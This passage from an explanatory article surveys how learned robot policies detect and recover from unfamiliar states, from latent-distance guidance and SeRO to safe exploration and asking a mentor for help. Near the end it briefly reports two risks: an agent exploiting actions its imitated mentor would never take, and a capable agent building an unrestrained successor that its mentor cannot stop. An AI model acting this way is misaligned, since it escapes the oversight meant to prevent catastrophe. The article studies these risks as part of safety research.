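| Square | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
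| Transport | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tool Hang | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Push-T | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Libero-10 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The policies for the first four tasks learned from 20 percent of the available demonstrations. On Tool Hang, the advantage over the uncorrected policy shrank as the share of demonstrations used approached 100 percent.

Most of these runs started normally, so the table mainly shows that the method stops small errors from growing. Two tests on real robot arms come closer to testing recovery. In one, the arm had to handle a cup and a saucer, but its wrist camera started out pointing at neither. In the run that Sun and Song illustrate, the uncorrected policy kept moving the arm the wrong way until a joint reached its limit, while the corrected policy tilted the camera down, found the objects and finished the task. In the other, the arm had to thread a belt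 around two pulleys from varied starting positions, and the correction raised the success rate from 55 to 75 percent in 40 trials.

Sun and Song acknowledge that their method corrects only short, local deviations. It might help the delivery robot when one wheel has dropped off the paving, but probably not when the robot is at the bottom of the bank. The earlier *Back to the Manifold* (2022) also adds recovery to policies trained on recorded data, but it trains a separate policy to push the robot back toward familiar states.

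### Resuming a task after a swerve

Sometimes a robot leaves familiar states to avoid a collision. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an arm that swerves away from people and objects that come too close. Sensors on the arm detect them through changes in the surrounding electric field, so the arm can avoid a hand that its cameras can't see. But the swerve may leave the arm in a position that no demonstration contained.

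Stopping instead of swerving doesn't always work either. In one trial, the obstacle stayed within range, so the arm stood still until time ran out. In others, the arm swerved, then simply continued, and hit the workspace or dropped its object.

Son and colleagues therefore added Latent Policy Barrier to guide the arm back. They compared two ways of training its dynamics model, using eight positions that the arm might be in after a swerve and ten trials from each:

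- With no guidance, the arm completed the task in 25.0 percent of trials.
- With a model trained on the attempts of half-trained policies, as in the original method, it completed 63.8 percent.
- With a model trained on recordings of real swerves and what followed, it completed 91.3 percent.

The researchers collected those recordings by letting an obstacle interrupt the arm at unpredictable moments. If the arm couldn't resume the task by itself, a person guided it until it could.

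The last two figures show how much recovery depends on training with similar kinds of trouble. In the best result, the arm's positions were unfamiliar to the policy, but the dynamics model had learned from similar ones, so the result isn't a test of something wholly new. For a delivery robot, the equivalent would be to push it off the path on purpose, in many places, and record a person driving it back.

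### Learning a way back on the spot

If nobody prepared the robot for grass, it can keep learning while it is there. Kim and colleagues do this with SeRO, which retrains a robot that has already left familiar states. Its reward depends on where the robot is:

- In a familiar state, r is the ordinary task reward.
- In an OOD state, r = −λ · d(s′), where s′ is the next state, d is its "uncertainty distance" from the training data and λ is a weight.

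To calculate d, they run the policy's encoder several times on the same state with random parts switched off, and measure how much each output varies. Dividing each variance by the largest one recorded for that output gives values x₁, x₂ and so on between 0 and 1. The distance is a weighted average in which the most uncertain outputs count most:

d = Σ xᵢ² / Σ xᵢ

If three outputs have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.37 but d is 0.75. One very uncertain output is therefore enough to show that something is wrong.

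Kim and colleagues calculate d with a frozen copy of the original policy, so a robot that spends an hour on its back doesn't start to treat that position as normal.

Learning to get up can make a robot forget how to walk. SeRO counters this with a penalty of (1 − d) · KL(π ‖ π_original), where the KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Near familiar states, d is small and the penalty keeps the robot's policy close to the original. Far from them, d is close to 1, so the penalty is weak and the robot can try something else.

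The SeRO experiments used the four simulated robots whose performance had collapsed when they started overturned or lying down. When the robots kept receiving the ordinary task reward during retraining, none of them recovered. The four-legged walker, for example, learned to move without righting itself. When the robots received no reward until they reached a familiar state, they had to find one by chance, and the two-legged runner never did. With SeRO, all four robots got up and returned to roughly their original performance. They also recovered when SeRO had to estimate from d which states were familiar.

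However, these robots could practise repeatedly from the same bad position, whereas the delivery robot has only one attempt and could end up in the canal if it fails. Kim and colleagues also included only positions from which their robots could physically recover.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, study that harder case, which they call single-life reinforcement learning. The agent has data from a related environment and must complete its task once, in a single long trial, with nobody to reset it. They train a classifier to distinguish states in the earlier data from states in the current trial, and reward the agent for states that the classifier takes for earlier data:

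r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s))

Here q(s) is the classifier's probability that s came from the earlier data. A state with q = 0.1 adds 0.11 to the reward, and one with q = 0.9 adds 2.3.

On its own, this would reward the agent just as much for returning to the start of the task as for getting near the end. Chen and colleagues therefore weight each earlier state by exp(Q − b) when they train the classifier. Q is the future reward predicted from that state, scaled between 0 and 1, and b is the same prediction for the agent's current state. A state with Q = 0.9 then counts twice as much as one with Q = 0.2, which draws the agent toward familiar states closer to success.

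The tests used four simulated tasks, each with a change that the earlier data didn't contain. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded within 200,000 steps.

| Change | Task reward only | Plus a curiosity bonus | Plus a reward for any familiar state | Plus the value-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mug starts in a new place | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| A strong sideways wind | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
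| Hurdles in a runner's way | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Two kitchen jobs in one trial | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

With ten trials per condition, small differences mean little, but the curiosity bonus never increased the number of successes, while a reward for familiar states usually did. Without that reward, the agent relies on value predictions that are unreliable outside the earlier data. If those predictions are too high for an unfamiliar state, the agent can drift there and fail to return to familiar states.

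Recovery can be slow. The best method needed between 44,400 and 79,900 steps on average, with failed trials counted as 200,000. At ten steps a second, that is 1.2 to 2.2 hours of trial and error on the bank, though half the wind trials took less than three minutes. The method also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, which isn't true beside a canal.

### Practising corrections in advance

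Another approach is to train the policy before deployment to return to familiar states. This work is part of offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, note that such training usually leaves the agent's behaviour in unrecorded states uncontrolled. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes methods that only keep an agent's actions close to the recorded ones as overly restrictive and weak in unseen states.

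OOD state correction creates practice states by adding noise to recorded ones. Suppose a recording shows the delivery robot in the middle of the path and then 5 cm further on. The algorithm moves the starting point 10 cm to the right and trains the policy to get as close as possible to the original next position, so the policy learns to steer left. An early version, State Deviation Correction, did this with two learned models, one that predicted where an action leads and one that predicted which state normally comes next in the recordings.

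Predicting whole states is difficult when they are complicated. Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train an inverse dynamics model, I(a | s, s′), which estimates the action that explains a move from s to s′. They then train the policy to match it from the shifted state ŝ, by minimizing

KL( I(a | ŝ, s′) ‖ π(a | ŝ) )

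This provably has the same effect as matching the next states directly if ŝ is close to a recorded state and certain other conditions hold.

The closeness matters because the inverse model's training data is only approximately correct. It pairs the shifted starting point with the action from the original recording. In the example, that action was to drive straight ahead, so a robot starting 10 cm to the right would end up 10 cm to the right of its target. This error is tolerable when the shift is tiny, but it grows as the shift grows.

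Mao and colleagues add a preference about where to return. Their method, SCAS, replaces the recorded distribution of next states, N(s′ | s), with one that favours valuable states:

N\*(s′ | s) ∝ exp(αV(s′)) · N(s′ | s)

V(s′) is the future reward expected from s′, and α sets how much that reward affects the weighting. If two next states are equally common in the recordings and have values of 2 and 1, then with α = 1 the policy gives the better one a weight of 73 percent. A state that never followed s in the recordings has a weight of zero, however valuable it looks. Mao and colleagues argue that treating all familiar states as equally good destinations is a mistake when many of the recordings show poor behaviour.

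In a test with the two-legged runner, SCAS stayed almost entirely within the recorded states and away from the low-value ones. Two standard offline methods, which restrict only actions, often ended up in unfamiliar states with extremely low values.

This training requires no extra computation at the moment of the accident, since the correction is already part of the policy. But it covers only states close to the recorded ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, nearly all the practice states are within 30 cm of a recorded position, and the robot may be several metres down the bank. The noise also changes the robot's position without changing the ground. A model that has learned only from paving will predict the grip of paving for a practice state that is on grass, so the policy may learn a correction that doesn't work there.

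### Following a script

A designer can also write the recovery by hand. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) does this for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera and had learned only from successful runs. It retrains the robot's policy so that ordinary images produce latent states close to a standard normal distribution. An image whose latent state is far from that distribution triggers an alarm.

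The robot then works out which part of the image caused the alarm. A technique called Grad-CAM traces the score back through the network and produces a heatmap, which the robot divides into left, centre and right. The script is short:

- If the problem is on the right, turn left.
- If it is on the left, turn right.
- Otherwise, back up by replaying recent actions in reverse.
- If the alarm is still on after a set number of attempts, stop and call for help.

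Wang and colleagues ran 20 real-world trials for each type of problem. They compared the script with a version that responded to the same alarms with randomly chosen corrective actions. The table shows how often each version responded correctly. For a dead end or a failed sensor, the correct response was to ask for help.

| Problem | Heatmap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | 100% | 100% |
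| Dead end | 95% | 75% |
| Stuck among clutter, with a way out | 75% | 55% |
| Person or object suddenly close by | 85% | 55% |

Random choice works surprisingly often. The heatmap helped most when a person or object suddenly appeared nearby, raising the rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for clutter and for dead ends. With the heatmap, the robot also completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without human help, recovering from three failures.

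A person can read the script and predict what the robot will do, but each action in it rests on an assumption about the world. Replaying actions in reverse, for example, works only if the movements are reversible. If the delivery robot slid three metres down wet grass while its wheels were turning slowly forward, its log contains only a few centimetres of forward driving, and reversing those commands won't get it back up.

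### Triggering recovery on risk as well as uncertainty

The methods so far start recovery when a state looks unfamiliar. SeRO, for example, switches rewards when d crosses a threshold. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) compares that trigger with one based on predicted danger. In its experiments, robot arms learn a task by trial and error while a separate network, the safety critic, checks each action before the arm carries it out.

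The critic estimates two things in one calculation. The first is risk, the discounted probability that the action will eventually lead to a safety violation. The second is epistemic uncertainty about that estimate:

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1))

The network outputs all three quantities on the right, of which ν represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 2, raising ν from 2 to 20 lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.05. If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a recovery policy replaces the action.

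Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy in advance on recordings of a person steering the arm out of near-failures, with 150 to 200 recordings per task. The policy's reward is the negative of the predicted risk, so uncertainty helps determine when the arm should retreat but not where it should go. This division is sensible for a robot whose most familiar place might be dangerous, such as a road crossing, because reducing uncertainty could send it there.

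The experiments counted unsafe events during training on three tasks: pulling the middle block from a stack, fitting a nut onto a peg, and plugging in a USB connector. The first two were simulated, and the third used a real robot arm in three-hour sessions.

| Task | No recovery | Risk only | Risk or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 270 | 234 | 154 |
| Nut | 450 | 360 | 310 |
| USB connector | 56 | 32 | 15 |

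Across the three tasks, the combined trigger led to 23.5 percent fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1 percent fewer than uncertainty alone, which implies that uncertainty alone did slightly worse than risk alone, with about 695 events against 626. Each trigger catches cases that the other misses. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop a well-understood mistake, such as pushing the connector into the wrong part of the board, and risk alone relies on an estimate that may not be based on any data.

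The combined trigger didn't slow learning. On the real arm, the final policy plugged in the connector 83 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when only risk triggered recovery. Shithil and Liu stress that the critic and the recovery policy are both learned from limited data, so the method can't rule out violations.

### When the nearest familiar state is the wrong one

Latent distance measures how similarly the policy represents two situations, but it is a poor guide to whether the robot can get from one to the other. Suppose a robot's usual route crosses a canal by a bridge and continues along the far side. If the robot is at the water's edge, the nearest familiar state by this measure may be the paving two metres away across the water, even though the safe way back is five metres up the bank.

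A hedge causes a milder version of the same problem. To get around it, the robot first has to move away from the path, into even less familiar ground. Latent Policy Barrier looks only one chunk ahead and always tries to shorten the distance, so it can get stuck against the hedge. SeRO adds up rewards over time, so it can learn to take the detour once it has discovered it. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays put at d = 0.5 gets a total reward of −5. If it instead spends three steps at d = 0.8 and then reaches the path, the total is −2.2 before adding any reward for the task.

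A familiar state can also belong to the wrong stage of the task. If an arm drops its object halfway to the bin, the most similar expert image may show the arm in the same position with the object still in its gripper. The policy would then continue to the bin with an empty gripper. In one of Son and colleagues' runs without guidance, the arm didn't complete the task even though the distance fell to 8.0, below the threshold of 10 at which it counted as being back in familiar states.

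Chen and colleagues and Mao and colleagues weight familiar states by their value, which discourages pointless returns to the start. In Chen and colleagues' four tasks, agents succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with the weighted reward and 26 with the unweighted one. But going forward is sometimes wrong. An arm that has dropped its object has to go back a stage and pick it up, and the delivery robot's most valuable familiar state might be the doorstep across the canal. The designer can reduce both errors by recording what has happened to the object and by ruling out routes through known hazards before comparing distances.

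### When the guiding model is lost too

Every method that predicts how to return to familiar states relies on a model that may also be outside its training data. Son and colleagues compared two dynamics models that guided the same policy from the same positions, only one of which was trained on real swerves. That model did 27 points better, which suggests how much performance can suffer when the training data lacks such states.

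A model's errors are most dangerous when they make recovery look easy. Latent Policy Barrier searches for actions whose predicted result is close to an expert state. Berger and colleagues found that a model can falsely predict a return to familiar states, and in this search such errors would make bad actions look good. Sun and Song limit the damage by making only small corrections to the policy's own actions and by observing again after each partial chunk of actions. They didn't measure how often the predicted returns were false.

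The choice of latent state also matters, because guidance based on a poor measure of distance can be worse than no guidance. When Sun and Song used an encoder trained to reconstruct images instead of the policy's own encoder, the corrected policy succeeded on Square 47 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the uncorrected policy.

The robot can check its model's predictions without any extra model by comparing the predicted drop in its distance from familiar states with the drop it measures. If the model predicts distances of 9, 7 and 5 but the robot measures 9, 9 and 10, the predictions are wrong, and more of the same corrections will take the robot further from familiar states.

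### Switching back and forth

Recovery can also turn into a loop. Suppose the robot starts recovering when its distance exceeds 10 and returns control to the task policy when the distance falls below 10. It climbs the bank until the distance is 9.9, and then the task policy heads straight for the address across the grass. The distance rises to 10.1 and recovery starts again, so the robot keeps going back and forth on the bank.

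Shithil and Liu saw repeated switching between the task and recovery policies early in training, when the task policy kept proposing actions that the critic rejected. Wang and colleagues found that false patches in the heatmap sometimes steered the robot back into the clutter it had just left, and they suggest adding memory or smoothing the heatmap over time. Sun and Song found that setting the threshold for corrections too low made the arm stall, especially when it had to insert a hook into a base on Tool Hang, while setting it too high made corrections too rare.

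It helps to have a second, lower threshold for ending recovery. The robot could start recovering at 10 and continue until the distance has stayed below 6 for several observations. This rule would also have prevented recovery from ending at the state that scored 8.0 in Son and colleagues' run. If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, the robot will keep retreating from positions that its task policy could handle.

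Two thresholds don't correct the task policy's mistakes, though. In Shithil and Liu's experiments, interventions became rarer because the task policy was still learning. A policy that no longer learns will make the same mistake each time it regains control, so a robot that returns to the same leaf-covered bend will probably slip again. The robot should record where it left the path and slow down or take another route there. It also needs a limit on how many times it tries to return, after which it should stop acting as though it can find its way back.

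## What to do when no safe way back is known

The delivery robot has used up its attempts to climb the grass bank, and it can't predict any other route reliably. It can try something new, stay where it is or call a person. Trying something new is risky because the robot could fall into the canal somewhere below, which it couldn't undo. If it could undo every mistake, it would risk only losing time.

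### Why trial and error can't find the point of no return safely

A state is irreversible if no policy leads from it back to the states the agent came from. Most guarantees about exploration assume that no such states exist. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from every state to every other, so that an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. They note that most physical systems aren't ergodic and would break before exploring much. To avoid irreversible states, a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if switched off, and a skier stays out of a valley with no lift out.

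An agent using trial and error can identify an irreversible state only by entering it and failing to leave. A robot at the top of a slope, for example, can't tell whether it could climb back up, and rolling down to find out may strand it.

Spacing out risky experiments doesn't help in the long run. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that eventually act optimally in any computable environment, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. The general proof assumes that no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever, but the result holds for existing agents of this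 kind even without that assumption.

### Acting only where return is likely

An agent can instead take only actions that leave it able to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel require this with a chosen probability δ. The policy an agent uses to explore from its home state is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ.

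Simpler definitions of a safe way back handle uncertainty badly. Suppose the only way home leads through a gate that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. An agent that averages the two possibilities treats each push as an independent 50 percent chance of opening the gate, so it calculates a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of ten pushes will work. The true chance is 50 percent, because a locked gate stays locked. The agent also has to know which way leads back, not just that one exists, as in the example of the two corridors in the fog.

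Checking whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so it can be impractical for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They take the average model and subtract a penalty of 2p(1 − p) for each uncertain move, where p is the probability that the move succeeds. For the gate, the penalty is 0.5 per push, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 50 percent to 0. The method can therefore reject plans that are safe enough, but it won't accept one that breaks the limit if the agent's beliefs about the environment are sound.

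In one test, a simulated Mars rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. With no return requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 35,975 when the rover needed a 70 percent chance of return, 12,660 at 90 percent and 7,680 at 98 percent. At 100 percent, the rover could not explore. On this map, some caution helped the rover learn more, but requiring near-certainty removed most of that gain.

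### Safe, reachable and returnable

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) separates the danger of a state from the difficulty of leaving it. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its trusted set only if the agent can classify the state as safe, reach it in one move from a trusted state, and return from it through safe states. To classify states it hasn't visited, the agent measures a property such as slope or firmness and assumes that nearby states have similar values.

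Suppose the delivery robot faces six squares of ground, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F directly below them. It can move left or right along a row and drop from any top square to the one below. A ledge stops it from climbing back up, except by a ramp from F to C. A square is safe if its firmness is at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 from one square to the next.

The robot starts on A, which it knows is safe, and measures a firmness of 4. B and D are one square away, so their firmness is at least 3. C and E, two squares away, have at least 2, and F, three squares away, might have only 1. The robot could drop to D in one move, but its only way back would lead through F, so it goes to B instead. There it measures 4 again. F is two squares from B, so its firmness is at least 2, and the robot now knows it can get back from the lower row.

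| Square | After measuring A | After measuring B |
|---|---|---|
| B | Trusted | Trusted |
| C | Safe, but two moves away | Trusted |
| D | Safe and one move away, but no known way back | Trusted |
| E | Safe, but two moves away and no known way back | Trusted |
| F | Might be too soft | Safe, but two moves away |

If B had measured 3, F could still have been too soft, and the robot would have had to go on to C before trusting the lower row.

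The real algorithm can use inexact measurements. It uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and an uncertainty at each point from nearby measurements. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires that the safety measure varies smoothly, that the result of each move is known, and that the starting set is already safe.

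In a Mars simulation run by its developers, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area around a crater that the rover couldn't have left if it had entered. A version without the return test never attempted a steep slope but soon ran out of safe moves. A version that checked for a way back but ignored steepness crossed the crater's edge and then attempted an unsafe climb. The developers used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs.

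### Carrying a backup plan at every step

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, apply the same principle to continuous movement. The designer supplies a safe region and a simple controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, these might be the centre of a lane at low speed and a controller that holds the car there. The planner, SafeMPC, then works as follows:

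1. Plan T actions and calculate, after each one, a region that contains the true state with high probability.
2. Accept the plan only if all these regions respect the safety limits and the last lies entirely inside the safe region.
3. Carry out the first action, observe and plan again.
4. If no new plan qualifies, carry out the next action of the old one. When the old plan runs out, switch to the safe controller.

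Suppose the robot plans to edge onto the grass, brake, and reverse twice to the paving. After edging forward, it can't find a new plan that qualifies, so it brakes and reverses as already planned. The safe controller then keeps it on the paving.

Koller and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits at every step with a chosen probability, if it starts in the safe region and the errors in its prior model are smooth enough. A longer backup plan isn't always better. In simulations of an upright pendulum, four-step plans gathered the most information. One-step plans allowed little exploration, and with five steps the predicted regions grew so large that fewer plans qualified as safe.

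*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) later used the method to solve a cart-pole task with safety limits. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) turned the same idea into a safety filter that allows a learned action only if a backup plan exists from the resulting state.

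### Starting outside the safe set

All these methods assume that the agent starts somewhere safe, and Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee, for example, covers only returning to where the run began. If the run begins on the bank, that means returning to the bank.

SafeMDP has no trusted square to expand from, though the operator could declare the robot's current position safe because the robot is standing there undamaged. Turchetta and colleagues accept a starting set of one state if some action keeps the agent there, so a parked robot would qualify if staying parked really is safe. But the smoothness assumption may still fail. Firmness might change by at most 1 per metre along the footpath but drop from 4 to 0 at the edge of the canal. A robot that measured 4 on the last metre of grass would conclude that the first metre of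 water had a firmness of at least 3.

SafeMPC would start with no old plan to continue, and its safe controller has no guarantee on the bank. It might still find a qualifying plan there, and the proof would then apply from then on, provided the predicted regions were correct. However, the robot collected its data on paving. If its uncertainty grows on grass, as it should, the regions become too large for any plan to qualify, but if it doesn't grow, a dangerous plan may qualify. To get a trustworthy guarantee on the bank, the robot needs information its own data doesn't contain.

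### Why some outside help is necessary

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note that if an agent can learn only by trying actions, any untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster". They therefore let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and measure how much more likely the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe over a whole run. The chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, so a 99.9 percent chance per step leaves only a 37 percent chance over 1,000 steps.

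Their first theorem is about an agent that asks questions on a shrinking share of its T steps as T grows. In the worst case, this agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and assigns each section its right action independently. The agent can't use an answer from one section to work out what to do in another, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

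The second theorem is positive, but it needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's advice for one situation must work almost as well in similar ones. The agent mostly follows a policy fitted to the mentor's answers and occasionally asks at random. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. The fitting keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each. If n numbers describe a situation, the bounds have this form, with constants left out:

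extra chance of catastrophe: T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T

The first quantity falls to zero as T grows, and the second grows more slowly than T. With n = 1 and a million steps, the powers of T are 0.01 and 100,000. With n = 10 they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent may still be asking most of the time. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so these bounds are of little use for the delivery robot unless something first reduces the image to a few relevant numbers.

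*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. The average shortfall and the rate of questions again both approach zero as the run gets longer.

### Pessimism about the unknown

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models and selects the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

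Suppose the robot has four models of the bank, with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent. Crossing the grass is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the first three and 0 in the last, where the ground gives way. Waiting is worth 0.3 in all of them. With β = 0.9, the robot considers only the first three models and crosses, because the worst case is 0.7. With β = 0.96, it includes the fourth and waits.

The agent hands control to the mentor if every policy has a worst case of zero. It also hands over control, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate.

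Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as driving into a canal. For each such event, the agent's collection contains a doom model that matches reality until the event first occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event hasn't happened yet, no past observation can count against this model. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over control. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it.

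The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave the doom model. If w is one in 100,000, guaranteeing a chance of failure below 1 percent requires a β above 0.9999999. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and it covers only first occurrences, so once the robot has slid down a bank, the guarantee no longer applies to another slide. Computing the full agent is also impractical in any complex setting.

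### Yielding when the predicted value falls

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler rule that produces similar caution. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue in familiar circumstances. In a novel situation, it can't rule out a permanent reward of −L, and it has little to gain by taking the risk. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

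If the agent assigns probability p to a permanent −L and otherwise expects at most 1, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The value reaches the threshold once p is 2 percent if L = 99, or 0.2 percent if L = 999.

The paper's capability theorem covers an agent that also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over occasionally, and less often as time goes on. In the long run, this agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on nearly every step. Over T steps, the number on which it falls noticeably short grows roughly as T^(2/3), so their share shrinks to zero.

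The safety theorem guarantees that the agent's own reward-seeking policy doesn't act when the situation is novel enough. A moment is novel if a short program reading the agent's history would stop at exactly that point, as "stop the first time the robot touches water" would. So with a large enough L, this policy never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, so the protection is weakest for harms that are complicated to describe.

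Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly. The agent also avoids both harmless and dangerous novelty, which may keep it from achieving more than its mentors can. A capable agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Whether anyone can take over in time

These theorems assume that a mentor is available at every step, but the robot may have no signal at the bottom of the bank. Even a working connection can be too slow. Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes for a Mars rover, which could travel about 20 metres before new instructions arrived.

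An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that an agent with this option can sometimes learn safely by acting only when inputs look familiar. But the agent has no safe way to begin exploring if every input is far from anything it knows.

A stored imitation of the mentor is an unreliable substitute for the mentor. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a novel situation, an ideal imitator can't rule out actions the mentor would never take. An agent that seeks reward while staying close to the imitation can exploit those actions. An imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain avoids this problem, but it needs someone available to answer.

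Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a trusted policy instead of a person, as do Ebtekar and Cohen, so a simple onboard controller could take over when the signal fails. The controller would first need testing on slopes and in fog.

Whoever takes over must also be competent in that state. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are worthless if the mentor would drive into the canal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. The mentor only has to choose a safe action, not recognize every dangerous one. But an operator who drives well on the footpath may drive badly on wet grass with a grey camera image. Practising takeovers from bad positions would help, as would handing over control before the position gets that bad.

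The faster a robot moves, the earlier it must ask for help. If an operator needs ten seconds to connect and understand the scene, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels five metres before the operator can act. It therefore needs a backup plan that keeps it safe for at least ten seconds, and it should call while it still has one. InFeR's script, which calls for help only after several failed attempts, could call too late on a slope.

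Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, study this timing in a two-legged robot whose fallback is a policy for regaining balance. A monitor learns which states allow this policy to bring the robot to a stable stance within three seconds, and it triggers the policy before a fall becomes unavoidable. Like UNISafe, the monitor treats high uncertainty as failure. To keep this from ruling out too many states, the researchers push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states during training and record whether it recovers.

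### Whether stopping is safe

Stopping is an action too, and its result depends on the agent's state. A delivery robot that stops on a footpath is a minor obstacle. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

The fallback should be a controller that keeps the system in a region the designer has checked. For a car, Koller and colleagues give the example of driving slowly in the centre of its lane rather than stopping. Driving slowly might still be dangerous in fast traffic, where the safe region could be a lay-by instead. The car would then always need a backup plan for reaching a lay-by, including when it has passed one and is approaching the next.

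On the bank, stopping is the best choice if the brakes hold. The robot can check this by braking and monitoring whether its position and tilt keep changing. If it is still sliding toward the water, it may have to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk, such as turning across the slope, even though none of the guarantees covers that choice.

### Whether a pessimist ever acts

An agent that assumes the worst may see a possible disaster in every option, including waiting. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent avoids permanent paralysis by ignoring the least probable models and learning from a mentor who keeps acting. As evidence accumulates, the models that remain probable come to predict the results of the agent's policy accurately. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's,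 while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

That reply works better over a lifetime than in an emergency. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the learning takes, and Ebtekar and Cohen's rates describe long runs. A robot that first meets wet grass when it is already sliding has no time to gather reassuring evidence. Like the cautious agents that Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained, it must already have learned that its safe option is safe. Waiting also uses up the battery, so the robot should send its last known position first.

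## Testing whether an agent recovers

A claim that a robot recovers in 80 percent of trials could mean that it noticed the problem, got back to the path or delivered the parcel. A test should measure these separately, along with any harm the agent does on the way:

- Detection delay is the time between the start of the trouble and the alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary runs in which the agent raises an alarm.
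- The return rate is the share of runs in which an agent that has left familiar states gets back to them and stays there.
- Completion after return is the share of those returns that end with the task done.
- Irreversible failures are outcomes that nobody can undo, such as losing the robot in the canal.
- Unfinished runs end with the agent intact but the task incomplete when time runs out.
- The disruption rate covers runs that would have succeeded without help. It is the share of them that fail because the recovery system stepped in.

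*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI agents that control robots directly, reports recovery after each failed action separately from final success.

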